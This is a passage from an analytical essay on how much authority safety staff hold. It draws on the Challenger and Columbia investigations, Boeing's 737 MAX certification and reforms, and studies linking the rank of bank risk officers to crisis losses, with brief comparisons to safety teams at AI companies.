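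The evidence for delay was also stronger than anyone on the call realised. The managers compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which were scattered between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. This figure slightly overstates the strength of the evidence, because it uses a dividing line chosen after seeing the data. Still, the comparison needed only a list of past flights and an hour's work, and neither NASA nor Thiokol had done it.

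Allan McDonald, who represented the booster's manufacturer, Thiokol, at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the call ended. NASA's managers told him that it was not his concern and that they would pass on his worries in an advisory capacity. An advisory role is the weakest of Abbott's settlements. Mulloy then telephoned the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, about the weather in the booster recovery area. He did not mention the O-rings, which he considered a matter for his own level of management and already resolved. Aldrich and three other senior officials, including the launch director, later testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

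### The missing safety staff

The people on that call were engineers and managers. NASA also employed safety, reliability and quality staff, but the Commission noticed after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned them. Nobody had thought to invite any of them to the call, and none sat on the team that made the decisions during the countdown.

NASA's safety programme had lost both staff and standing. The Chief Engineer had overall responsibility for it and a headquarters staff of 20, but only two of them worked on shuttle safety, one for a quarter of his time and the other for a tenth, or about a third of a full-time job between them. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. After the test flights, NASA declared the shuttle "operational", and managers apparently concluded that routine flights needed less checking.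 Marshall's safety workforce shrank while the number of flights rose.

The safety staff caused some of the loss themselves. In 1983 the director of safety at the Johnson Space Center in Houston proposed a change that meant the centres no longer had to report most flight-safety problems and trends to the programme's managers. He later said he had been trying to streamline the system. Soon after the change, O-ring problems became much more frequent. The field joints, the type that failed on Challenger, had shown one anomaly in the first nine flights, but from the tenth flight on, more than half the missions had one. Marshall's head of quality admitted that the data "just jumps off the page at you" when it is properly assembled.

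The Commission believed that a working safety organisation could have prevented the Challenger accident. A few more safety staff with time to plot the trend might well have found it. It is less certain that they could have got anyone to act on it, since Thiokol's engineers knew more and had a vice-president on their side, yet failed to get the launch postponed the night before.

### Vaughan's account

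Most readers took a simple story from the Commission's report, in which managers under schedule pressure overruled engineers who knew better. They had good reason to, because the Commission found that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer".

The sociologist Diane Vaughan started from the same assumption. In *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004), she recounts how she chose Challenger as a case of organisational misconduct and then had to abandon that explanation. In the thirteenth month of her research, she examined three of the apparent rule violations and found that NASA's managers had followed the rules. For example, NASA had placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters in 1985, and Mulloy had waived it before each of the next six flights. To the Commission, this looked like ignoring a safety order. According to Vaughan,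 a constraint within NASA meant that an item needed an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record of that review.

Vaughan's book, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), is based on the Commission's files, including transcripts of 160 interviews, and on her own interviews. It attributes the accident to the normalisation of deviance. The designers had expected no O-ring erosion. When a ring came back damaged, engineers investigated, worked out how much damage the joint could tolerate, and classed the risk as acceptable. After the next flight returned safely, they used the accepted level of damage as the baseline for judging the next anomaly. Vaughan traced this sequence through successive launches.

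Managers and engineers had agreed at each step to accept the O-ring problem, and the engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch had produced the charts that justified flying. Boisjoly, one of those engineers, testified about the test results that had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly under normal conditions. In December 1985 another Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, wrote to McDonald, who directed the motor project at Thiokol, asking to close the problem in the tracking system while Russell's own team was still trying to fix it. Four days later, McDonald asked NASA to close it. When the Commission's chairman asked Russell why he had wanted to close it, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it."

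Vaughan gives two reasons why nobody broke the pattern. The first is what she calls the culture of production. Congress and the White House had restricted NASA's budget and judged the agency by its efficiency. Engineers are trained to work within costs and schedules, and they found the resulting compromises normal. "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings," one booster manager told her. He said he had spent far more time on parachutes than on the joints, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster in the sea.

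She calls the other structural secrecy, meaning that the organisation's layers kept people from seeing how serious the problem was, without anyone having to conceal it. The material got shorter at each level of review, from the contractor up through NASA. In one example from the Commission's documents, Thiokol and Marshall prepared an 18-page briefing after the cold flight of January 1985 that identified low temperature as a concern. By the time it reached the top review, it was a one-page chart that listed the risk as acceptable and did not mention temperature.

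This account does not fit well with a theory based on occupations. "We are all engineers by training," a NASA manager told Vaughan, "so by training we think alike". Hardy and Mulloy were engineers too. Lund gave two different answers in one evening, with the same education and the same charts, because Mason asked him to play a different role. A census of NASA's staff by training would not have shown this. The engineers also disagreed among themselves. Vaughan reports that 15 working engineers took part in the teleconference and that the Commission called only the seven who opposed the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching, which may also be true, since those who were content to launch could have kept quiet.

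Vaughan's critics object mainly to the word "mistake". Allinson's *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (1998) argues that the word hides a series of choices. NASA chose Thiokol's design even though it had ranked last of four on engineering merit. The agency also cut its safety staff and never told the crew about the O-rings. Allinson draws much of this from Vaughan's own book, and asks how she can document that top officials deliberately weakened the safety system and still call the outcome routine. He also considers it irrelevant that the managers broke no rule by keeping the argument from their superiors, because an emergency is when someone should break one. Boisjoly made a related complaint when he read Vaughan's manuscript, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets."

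The documents partly support these critics. Vaughan plays down Boisjoly's July 1985 memo warning of catastrophe because "catastrophe" was an official category that applied to hundreds of shuttle parts. But in October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the seal work with the word "HELP!", which was not an official term. Ebeling told other members of the team that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the joint. When asked whether he had raised this more widely, he said, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." So some engineers had stopped regarding the damage as normal months before the launch. Vaughan's theory explains how the damage became acceptable better than it explains why these men's alarm got no further.

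The two accounts also lead to different remedies. If a few managers behaved badly, replacing them, as NASA did, should help. But if Vaughan is right, their successors will do much the same under the same budget and reviews.

### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but could not see the damage. They wanted military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing in orbit, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counted three separate requests. The shuttle's managers rejected the requests or did not pursue them. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through a hole in its leading edge and the shuttle broke up over Texas.

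Vaughan's *NASA Revisited* describes how managers concluded, without adequate data, that the foam strike on Columbia was a "turnaround" issue, meaning a repair to make after landing. Foam had hit the shuttle on every mission, and NASA had repeatedly classed it as an acceptable risk. The burden of proof had again shifted to the engineers. Managers wanted them to show a "mandatory need" for pictures of the wing, but they could hardly do that without knowing how badly the foam had damaged it, and they needed the pictures to find out.

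The best evidence for Vaughan's theory is that all this happened again 17 years later with different people. The Board's report largely adopts her explanation, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because she worked on the Board's staff and helped write the report.

Unlike before Challenger, safety staff attended the meetings before the Columbia accident, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they were passive and did not pass on other people's concerns. NASA had told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". But *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, a chapter of the Board's report, found that shuttle safety personnel often accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis, even when they had better tools available. The programme they were checking paid for their work and had most of the data and analysts.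 Safety officers who disagreed had to argue their case in committee against people who nearly always knew more.

Safety staff therefore did not have much standing, even though they were invited to the meeting. They had a place in the decision, which is one of the signs of standing set out earlier, but they lacked independent resources. In practice, they also did not use the power to stop work that NASA said everyone had.

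The staff mix had changed in the 1990s. John Logsdon, a member of the Board, told PBS that NASA cut both the shuttle's budget and its workforce by 40% to pay for other projects. According to the Board, about 30,000 people worked on the shuttle in 1993 and about 17,500 in 2002. The number of NASA's own employees fell faster than the number of contractors, from about 3,800 to 1,700. In 1996 NASA gave a single company, United Space Alliance, the main contract for running the shuttle, which included many inspections and routine safety tasks that government staff had done.

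NASA lost more than half of its shuttle employees who could check a contractor's analysis for themselves, but its share of the shuttle workforce fell only from about 13% to 10%. Each NASA employee had roughly nine contractors to oversee, up from seven. By contrast, a safety team at a growing AI company can double in size while its share of the staff falls.

The estimate of the foam damage to Columbia shows how such a transfer can affect a judgment. The engineers used a computer model that Boeing, a contractor, had built from tests with far smaller debris. Boeing had been moving this work from California to Texas, and the Houston engineer who ran the model had used it only twice before. The engineer had doubts about applying it to so large a piece of foam but did not consult the more experienced team in California. The model predicted damage deep enough to matter, but the engineers discounted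 that result because the model usually overestimated. The findings that reached the shuttle's managers left out most of the uncertainty.

This does not prove that the cuts caused the accident. The budget fell along with the workforce, and the agency was under pressure to finish its part of the International Space Station by February 2004. NASA had also been accepting foam strikes since the first shuttle flight, long before the cuts. The Board did show that fewer people at NASA were in a position to question what contractors told them, and that none of them did so effectively in January 2003. The comparison with AI companies is also limited because NASA was cutting staff, while OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring thousands of people.

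### An independent technical authority

After the Challenger accident, the Commission recommended a safety office independent of the programmes. NASA created one under a new associate administrator, who reported directly to the head of the agency. The office could set policy for the safety staff who did the daily work at the space centres, but it could not fund them, so they still depended on the centres and the shuttle programme for their pay.

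The Columbia Board went further. Its executive summary, as reproduced by Spaceflight Now, called for a technical authority with "complete control over specifications and requirements, and waivers to them", and a separate safety organisation with line authority over safety staff at every level. NASA headquarters would fund the technical authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Board member Stephen Turcotte, according to the journalist Graham Warwick.

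The Board's main model was the US Navy. In 1963 the submarine Thresher sank on a test dive with 129 people aboard, and the Navy responded by creating a submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE. It covers the parts that keep water out of the hull and those that let a flooding submarine surface. The programme manager, who is responsible for cost and delivery, can ask for a waiver of a technical requirement but cannot grant one. A separate engineering authority controls the requirements and decides on any exception, and a third group audits the work and requires documentary proof that each critical part meets the standard. In Abbott's terms, this is a division of labour, whereas NASA's safety staff had been advisers.

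The Navy has never lost a submarine that the programme had certified. The Board also admired the Navy's nuclear reactor organisation, which had taught more than 5,000 of its people the lessons of Challenger since 1996. Neither is a perfect match for the shuttle, because the Navy builds many similar vessels and can keep one in port, while each shuttle flight was closer to an experiment. Strict control of requirements works best when the requirements are right, and nobody may yet know the right requirements for a new technology.

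NASA accepted the recommendation. In 2003 it set up an engineering and safety centre whose experts could examine problems in any programme, and a NASA team led by Al Diaz looked at how the Board's findings applied to the rest of the agency. *Organizational Structure*, a chapter of that team's report, stated that NASA's safety and engineering organisations "lack authority and independence". By 2005 the Chief Engineer held the new technical authority and delegated it to named specialists. A year later NASA revised the scheme, passing much of the authority to engineers at its centres, who stayed outside the programmes' chain of command but were closer to the work.

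An independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations that the Board wanted carried out before another flight, according to BTW Media. Seven of the group's members added a statement sharply criticising the rigour of NASA's leadership. Discovery flew in July 2005 and shed another large piece of foam, which missed the shuttle. NASA stopped flights again to redesign the tank.

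The shuttle then completed 21 more missions without losing a crew before it retired in 2011. This record is only weak evidence that the shuttle had become safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would still have had about a two-in-three chance of completing the 22 flights after Columbia safely.

### Deference to expertise, and Perrow's objection

Many commentators attributed both accidents to failures of culture. *NASA Cultures*, part of a NASA history volume, quotes the political scientist Todd La Porte calling organisational culture a "slippery concept". Silbey (2009) notes that sociologists who study accidents tend to be sceptical of "safety culture" as an explanation. The term can easily become a label for whatever was wrong before an accident. La Porte and his colleagues took a more concrete approach by studying organisations that ran dangerous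 technology with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which they called high-reliability organisations.

The management scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later summarized this research in a few principles, one of which is deference to expertise. In ordinary conditions, senior people make the decisions. When something unexpected happens, whoever knows most about the problem decides, however junior, until the danger has passed. On the deck of an aircraft carrier, the lowest-ranking sailor can halt a landing if he sees something wrong. Under this principle, Boisjoly's judgment would have taken precedence over Mason's.

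Deferring to experts is harder than it sounds, because someone still has to decide who the expert is. Thiokol's engineers were not unanimous, at least in private. Columbia's managers consulted and deferred to a respected specialist, who shared their view that the foam was not a danger to the flight. He was an expert in the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, but the foam had hit a panel made of a different material, about which he knew much less.

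The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a more basic objection after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people organise them. These systems are interactively complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow thought no organisation could meet the demands of both, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control and rehearsed responses. Extra safety devices do not solve the problem, since each adds parts that can interact with the rest.

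The two accidents are poor examples of Perrow's "normal accident", although the shuttle was complex and tightly coupled. Allinson points out that Perrow himself did not count Challenger as one. Engineers had seen the damaged O-rings and the falling foam for years and had written reports about both, so an independent authority with control over waivers could have grounded the shuttle for either. For combinations of faults that no engineer had yet imagined, where such an authority could have done nothing, Perrow advised loosening the coupling or, if the possible harm was great enough, giving up the technology.

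## Boeing: engineers under business units and the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 dived into the sea off Indonesia. Less than five months later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed all 346 people aboard. Both aircraft were new Boeing 737 MAXs whose flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading.

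After the Columbia accident, investigators told NASA to take control of technical requirements away from managers responsible for cost and schedule. Boeing's engineers reported to such managers while designing the 737 MAX, in the business units that built and sold the aircraft. Some of these engineers also approved parts of the design on the government's behalf. In 2019 Boeing moved all its engineers into a separate reporting line under a chief engineer. That change is close to a test of what reporting lines can do, although Boeing changed many other things in the same years.

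### The merger and the popular story

Boeing merged with a rival manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997 and moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago in 2001. In the popular account, finance then displaced engineering and the 737 MAX crashes followed. Its proponents like to quote Harry Stonecipher, who ran McDonnell Douglas before becoming Boeing's president. He told the Chicago Tribune in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture "so it's run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". He added that Boeing was a great engineering firm, but that people invest in a company to make money.

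*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, draws on an 18-month investigation and about 600,000 pages of records. Its account of the merger's effects, though, relies mostly on press coverage and on current and former employees who had contacted the staff. These employees remembered an "engineer's paradise" in which costs and production schedules slowly came to drive decisions. Their accounts agree, but people who approach a congressional inquiry are probably unhappier than colleagues who don't.

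The economist William Lazonick noted that Boeing spent $60.5 billion on dividends and share buybacks between 2013 and 2019, and argued that this may have left too little for testing and safety analysis. Boeing could have afforded more testing, but the spending alone is not evidence that managers rejected a particular test to save money. The committee found a clearer case of cost influencing a safety decision. Despite an engineer's concerns, Boeing left synthetic airspeed, a backup calculation that helps expose faulty sensor readings, off the MAX because it would have added cost and might have required more pilot training.

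Competition explains much of Boeing's decision to put new engines on the 737, independent of the merger. In December 2010 Airbus launched a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. The next month James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's airliner business, told employees that he would rather design a new small aircraft than re-engine the 737. That spring, according to the New York Times, the chief executive of American Airlines called Boeing to say that his company was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. By the end of August Boeing had launched the re-engined 737, with commitments for 496 of them. An industry analyst put the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design. Boeing would have faced the same pressure from American Airlines if engineers had run the whole company, and Airbus had also chosen to re-engine an old design.

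The claim that Boeing lost expertise has firmer support in one field, human factors, which studies how people notice, understand and respond to the equipment they use. In February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress published *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, a report of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. The panel described how human factors specialists had worked closely with pilots and engineers in Seattle on the earlier 757 and 767 airliners, and how reorganisation, decentralisation, downsizing and the headquarters move then eroded their influence. The dispute over the MAX's software centred on how quickly pilots would react to it, a question that human factors specialists are trained to answer.

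### Delegated certification

The FAA must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers in the United States. The manufacturer has to show that the design complies with the regulations, and the FAA has to find that it does. The law allows the FAA to delegate much of its work to qualified employees of the manufacturer. Regulators in other countries also delegate, because these employees know the aircraft well and a regulator can't hire enough people to replace them.

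Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who each dealt regularly with an agency contact. A former Boeing engineer told the Seattle Times that "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they stopped deciding as the FAA would. Between 2005 and 2009, the agency brought in a new system under which it authorised the company, and the company chose and managed its own representatives. Boeing had about 1,500 of them. Boeing paid and supervised them, and they dealt with the FAA's technical experts through other Boeing staff. The conflict of interest was known, and in a 2015 settlement over other quality problems, the FAA made Boeing agree that the two people in charge of its representatives would not advocate for the company.

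An international team that reviewed the MAX's certification counted 24 engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, about one for every 60 representatives. The office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, and some of these staff were new. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

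In Abbott's terms, the FAA had kept intellectual jurisdiction, because it wrote the requirements and let others apply them. This arrangement works only if the regulator can still judge the work. The international team suspected that the FAA's engineers had become too little involved in the MAX to do so.

Only one passenger died on an American airline between 2010 and 2018. Defenders of delegation could cite this record, but it is weak evidence about the newer system because most of the aircraft flying in those years dated from the older one. The House committee thought the record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

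### Who knew about MCAS

The MAX's larger engines made it unstable in some situations. Boeing addressed this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

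In June 2013 Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. One warned in an internal email that if they emphasised that it was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing approved the proposed description. A Boeing lawyer told the committee in 2020 that the participants had agreed to keep the name MCAS.

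Training mattered because Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s to the MAX without expensive simulator sessions. Boeing was advertising by 2014 that they could, before the FAA had ruled on the question. DeFazio and Larsen, the two congressmen who led the investigation, reported that Boeing officials asked the FAA at least twice to leave MCAS out of pilots' manuals or training, arguing that the system would operate only far outside normal flight.

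Boeing engineers raised both problems that later proved fatal. In December 2015, one questioned MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft's trim because MCAS kept activating, a Boeing engineer serving as an FAA representative asked whether pilots could cope with repeated activation. Colleagues reviewed the question, decided that there was "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. Nobody told the FAA. According to the House committee's preliminary findings (2020), Boeing also withheld its knowledge that a pilot might have only 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to a mistaken activation before it became catastrophic.

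The representatives had considerable formal power because Boeing needed their approval. But their job was to check compliance with the rules, and they had no way to pursue an objection unless it matched a rule. Thiokol's engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe, while a worried engineer at Boeing had to find a regulation that the design broke, and regulators had not anticipated software like MCAS when they wrote the regulations.

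Michael Teal, the chief project engineer on the MAX, was also deputy manager of the programme to deliver it. The committee concluded that he approved MCAS without fully understanding it. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review but later handed them to Boeing. According to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, the agency did not fully understand the software until after the Lion Air crash. FAA staff then reviewed it and, in a February 2019 draft, found no breach of the regulations. An FAA employee printed a copy of the draft on 11 March, the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash.

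The Lion Air aircraft had malfunctioned in the same way on its previous flight. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain left this out of the maintenance log. The next crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control.

Engineers' own mistakes contributed to these failures, so managers silencing them is not a full explanation. The committee's list of causes begins with faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, followed by management's lack of openness and the FAA's weak oversight. Fear for their pay or promotion may have made some engineers readier to drop a concern. But engineers also reviewed these concerns and wrongly judged them minor.

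### Pressure at Boeing and at the FAA

In November 2016, Boeing surveyed the employees who acted on the FAA's behalf. More than 520 responded, and 39% of them perceived potential "undue pressure". Of those, 80% had encountered it more than once. Of all respondents, 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Their comments mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and the dual role of serving as both Boeing's experts and the FAA's representatives. Safety staff at AI companies also evaluate products made by the company that pays them.

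The committee sometimes said that 39% "had experienced" undue pressure, which is a stronger claim than the survey's finding that they perceived potential pressure. The survey also covered Boeing's other airliners, so it doesn't measure how many people felt pressure over the MAX. If Boeing had 1,500 representatives then, as it did a few years later, about a third of them replied. Even if none of the others had felt pressure, the roughly 200 who did would be one in seven of all representatives. The true share could also be above 39%, since frightened employees may avoid surveys.

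When Congress asked about the survey, Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive during both crashes, cited a different figure. He said that 97% of respondents understood the process for reporting undue pressure, though employees could understand the process and still be afraid to use it. Teal and the MAX's programme manager both knew of the survey and told investigators that they did not consider undue pressure a significant problem. Congress learned of the results from an individual, not from the documents that Boeing formally handed over, according to Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* (2019). The FAA opened investigations into possible violations in the delegation programme in June 2019 and March 2020.

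Boeing's control over salaries can't be the whole explanation, because FAA employees complained of pressure too. In a survey the agency commissioned in 2019 and 2020, 56% of respondents in its certification service thought that external pressure, for instance from industry, got in the way of safety decisions. One survey participant wrote that meetings with Boeing felt like going to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the 7,147 people in the wider safety organisation took part.

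The pilots' pedals control the 737's rudder through a single loop of cable, which fragments of a disintegrating engine could cut. FAA specialists wanted a safer design for the MAX, but their managers accepted Boeing's argument that further changes were impractical. One specialist reported this through an internal safety programme, and an expert panel met in November 2016 to review the case. Documents in the House committee's record of its October 2019 hearing show that the panel thought at least two alternatives still looked practical and that Boeing had not shown otherwise. The FAA certified the aircraft with the single cable anyway. The cable played no part in either MAX crash, and the FAA had recently reached a similar decision on the new A320, so the decision was not simply a favour to Boeing. But the specialists' managers overruled them even though neither manufacturer paid the specialists.

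### The 2019 change in reporting lines

After the second crash, Boeing's board set up a committee to examine how the company designed aircraft. On its advice, Boeing announced in 2019 that every engineer would report up to the chief engineer, who reported directly to the chief executive. A new safety organisation would answer both to the chief engineer and to a permanent safety committee of the board. In 2021 Boeing separated the management of the FAA's representatives from the design engineers and the business units, and the next year it gave the representatives an ombudsperson.

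These changes addressed two of the signs of standing set out earlier, the reporting line and the route of appeal. They fell short of the independent technical authority that the Columbia investigators wanted, because Boeing's chief engineer still reports to someone responsible for profits.

The 2024 expert panel examined how the new arrangement was working. Over about a year, its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by the company and its unions, and held over 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA employees. Their evidence on pressure is qualitative. They published no figure comparable to the 39% from 2016, so readers can't tell from the report whether pressure had become less common. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. If the briefings made them more guarded, the criticisms they did make deserve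 extra weight.

The FAA's expert panel credited the 2021 restructuring with reducing opportunities for interference and retaliation, but found that Boeing had not finished implementing it. Some engineers who acted for the FAA had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The written procedures that the panel saw still described the previous structure. Company supervisors who influenced these engineers' pay and careers also took part in the annual audit of their work for the FAA. Retaliation therefore remained possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings Boeing used to decide on furloughs. Some of the engineers said that after interference concerns came up, their managers behaved differently or they received new assignments they hadn't asked for.

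The panel found a similar gap in Boeing's wider safety culture. Senior managers described a commitment to safety that other employees often did not recognise. Many staff could not explain the company's safety programmes, and some doubted that its reporting system, Speak Up, was anonymous. They preferred to take concerns to their own manager, but Boeing did not consistently record those concerns. Some managers could end up investigating complaints from within their own chain of command.

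When the panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether its changes to the delegation system were working, the company provided none. Asking the representatives the 2016 questions again and publishing the answers would have been an easy way to find out.

New reporting lines also can't replace experienced staff who leave. The panel judged that Boeing had enough representatives for the time being, but that their experience was declining because senior staff had left or retired during the pandemic. The veterans who stayed had to do more of the approvals themselves, which left them less time to teach others.

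### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, seven weeks before the panel reported, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 six minutes after take-off from Portland. CBS News reported that eight of the 177 people aboard suffered minor injuries. Four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing. Michigan Public (2025) reported that any one of them could have prevented the accident, and investigators never found out who at Boeing's factory had put the plug back without them.

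The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, blamed a door plug blowout on Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its factory workers properly (*Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, 2025). The NTSB also found that the FAA had not made Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" problems with how the company handled the removal of parts.

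The 2019 reform moved engineers, not mechanics, but the engineers' new organisation did have a means of noticing the trouble in the factory. Boeing had adopted a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding risks anywhere in the company before they cause an accident. Staff within the engineering organisation ran the version for the airliner business, which the FAA accepted in 2020. That system failed to catch the trouble, and the NTSB criticised how it had performed in the two years before the blowout.

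Boeing also received a warning about its factory in the summer of 2018, when Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 assembly plant in Renton, near Seattle, urged the head of the 737 programme to pause production. Workers were exhausted, parts were arriving late and tasks were piling up out of order. Pierson said that a military operation would stop in such conditions. By his account, his boss replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing did not slow the line until after the second crash. The House committee found no evidence that the production problems contributed to either the 2018 or the 2019 crash. But Pierson's request shows that even a senior manager in the factory lacked the authority to stop production, and making engineers report to a chief engineer would not have given it to him.

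Changing the reporting lines was therefore worth doing but not enough. When the panel reported, Boeing had only partly carried out the 2021 restructuring, and managers could still use pay and furloughs to influence the people who approved designs. The factory also needed better training and records, and the FAA needed to enforce its own findings. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025) reported that by June 2025 the NTSB thought training and processes at Boeing and the FAA had improved since the accident, but that both still had to get better at identifying manufacturing risks. In September 2024, the FAA accepted all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations, including the seven addressed only to the agency.

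The 2019 reform also did little to change what Boeing rewarded its executives for. The panel calculated from the bonus formula that product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' annual bonuses in 2022, three years after the engineers had moved to their new reporting line.

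## Banks: the rank of risk managers measured against losses

Economists can compare dozens of roughly similar banks that gave their risk managers different ranks, a comparison that is not possible for engineers at Boeing because it has too few similar competitors. Large American banks disclose who runs their risk departments and what they pay their top executives, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 hit them all at once. Researchers have used these disclosures to measure the rank of risk managers and compare it with how badly each bank did.

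Lenders and traders decide what a bank lends and buys. Risk managers, usually under a chief risk officer, measure how much the bank could lose and set limits. Lenders and traders often earn bonuses on each year's profits, and may have spent the money before a rare, large loss arrives. The economists Anil Kashyap, Raghuram Rajan and Jeremy Stein argued in 2008 that such bonuses tempt people to exploit gaps in how a bank measures risk, and that risk managers who know this may still be unable to stop them. If they are right, risk managers need rank as well as good measurements.

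### The risk management index

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) built an index from six facts about each bank, four about the chief risk officer and two about the board committee that oversees risk.

| Part of the index | Average across all banks and years |
|---|---|
| The bank has a chief risk officer | 80.6% |
| The officer is an executive of the bank | 40.2% |
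| The officer is among the five highest-paid executives | 20.5% |
| The officer's pay, without shares and options, relative to the chief executive's total pay | 31.3% |
| An independent director on the risk committee has worked in finance | 30.7% |
| The risk committee met more often than the average bank's committee | 43.9% |

The researchers collected these facts by hand from the 1994 to 2009 filings of 72 listed companies, which held 78% of the assets of the American banking system at the end of 2007. They set the weight of each of the index's six parts using a statistical method called principal component analysis, so that the index captured as much as possible of what the parts had in common. This meant they did not have to judge for themselves how much each part should count.

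The pay figures are rough because companies had to disclose pay only for their five highest-paid executives. The researchers therefore knew a risk officer's actual pay in only about a fifth of cases. When the officer ranked lower, they assumed pay just below that of the fifth-highest earner. When a bank had no such officer, they used the finance chief's pay if they could. They point out that this makes risk management look stronger than it was at banks with weak risk officers, which should make any benefit of rank harder to find.

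The main measure of loss was "tail risk", a bank's average share-price fall on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 13 days. It averaged 4.7%. After adjustment for size, capital, bad loans and other differences, a rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower the following year. For an average bank, the shares would fall by 4.1% to 4.4% on those days instead of 4.7%.

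That difference is modest, but the results for the crisis look more impressive. Banks with a high index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in the next two years. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against relying on the size of these effects, since they come from comparing different banks over a short and unusual period. Having a chief risk officer was not enough to protect a bank from the crisis, since all of the banks had one by 2008, up from 40% in 1994.

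The researchers also tried to separate the risk officer's rank from the board's oversight. Fewer bad loans, lower tail risk and better share returns during the crisis were linked mainly to an experienced, active risk committee. Only higher profits were linked mainly to a better-paid risk officer. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither measure alone had a statistically significant link with tail risk, although the full index did. Raising the risk officer's pay without changing the board might therefore achieve very little.

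It is also unclear what the strong risk departments did differently. Their banks seemed to have held fewer of the private mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but this result faded once the researchers accounted for the very largest banks holding a disproportionate share.

### Reporting to the board

The main index does not include the officer's reporting line, which Boeing changed for its engineers in 2019. In an appendix, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) added reporting to the board as a seventh item and got similar results. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined the reporting line on its own. It recorded how 85 large American banks were organised in 2006 and followed their shares from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank lost about a quarter of its market value.

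In the basic comparison, banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had returns about 24 percentage points higher than otherwise similar banks, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points lower. The proposed explanation is that a chief executive who wants growth has little reason to pass on bad news about risk.

These effects are enormous, but they come from only 13 banks. Seven had a risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. One or two unusual banks in either group could account for much of the difference. Aebi and colleagues got similar results when they changed the other variables in the calculation, but this is only limited reassurance because each calculation relied on the same few banks. With so few, it might be more informative to find out what each officer did in 2006.

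Two other signs of rank did not help. Banks with a risk officer on the executive board had no better share returns than the rest, and banks with a separate risk committee had worse returns unless the committee met often. By the basic estimate, the committee had to meet about seven times a year before its bank had better returns than one with no committee, and the average was about four.

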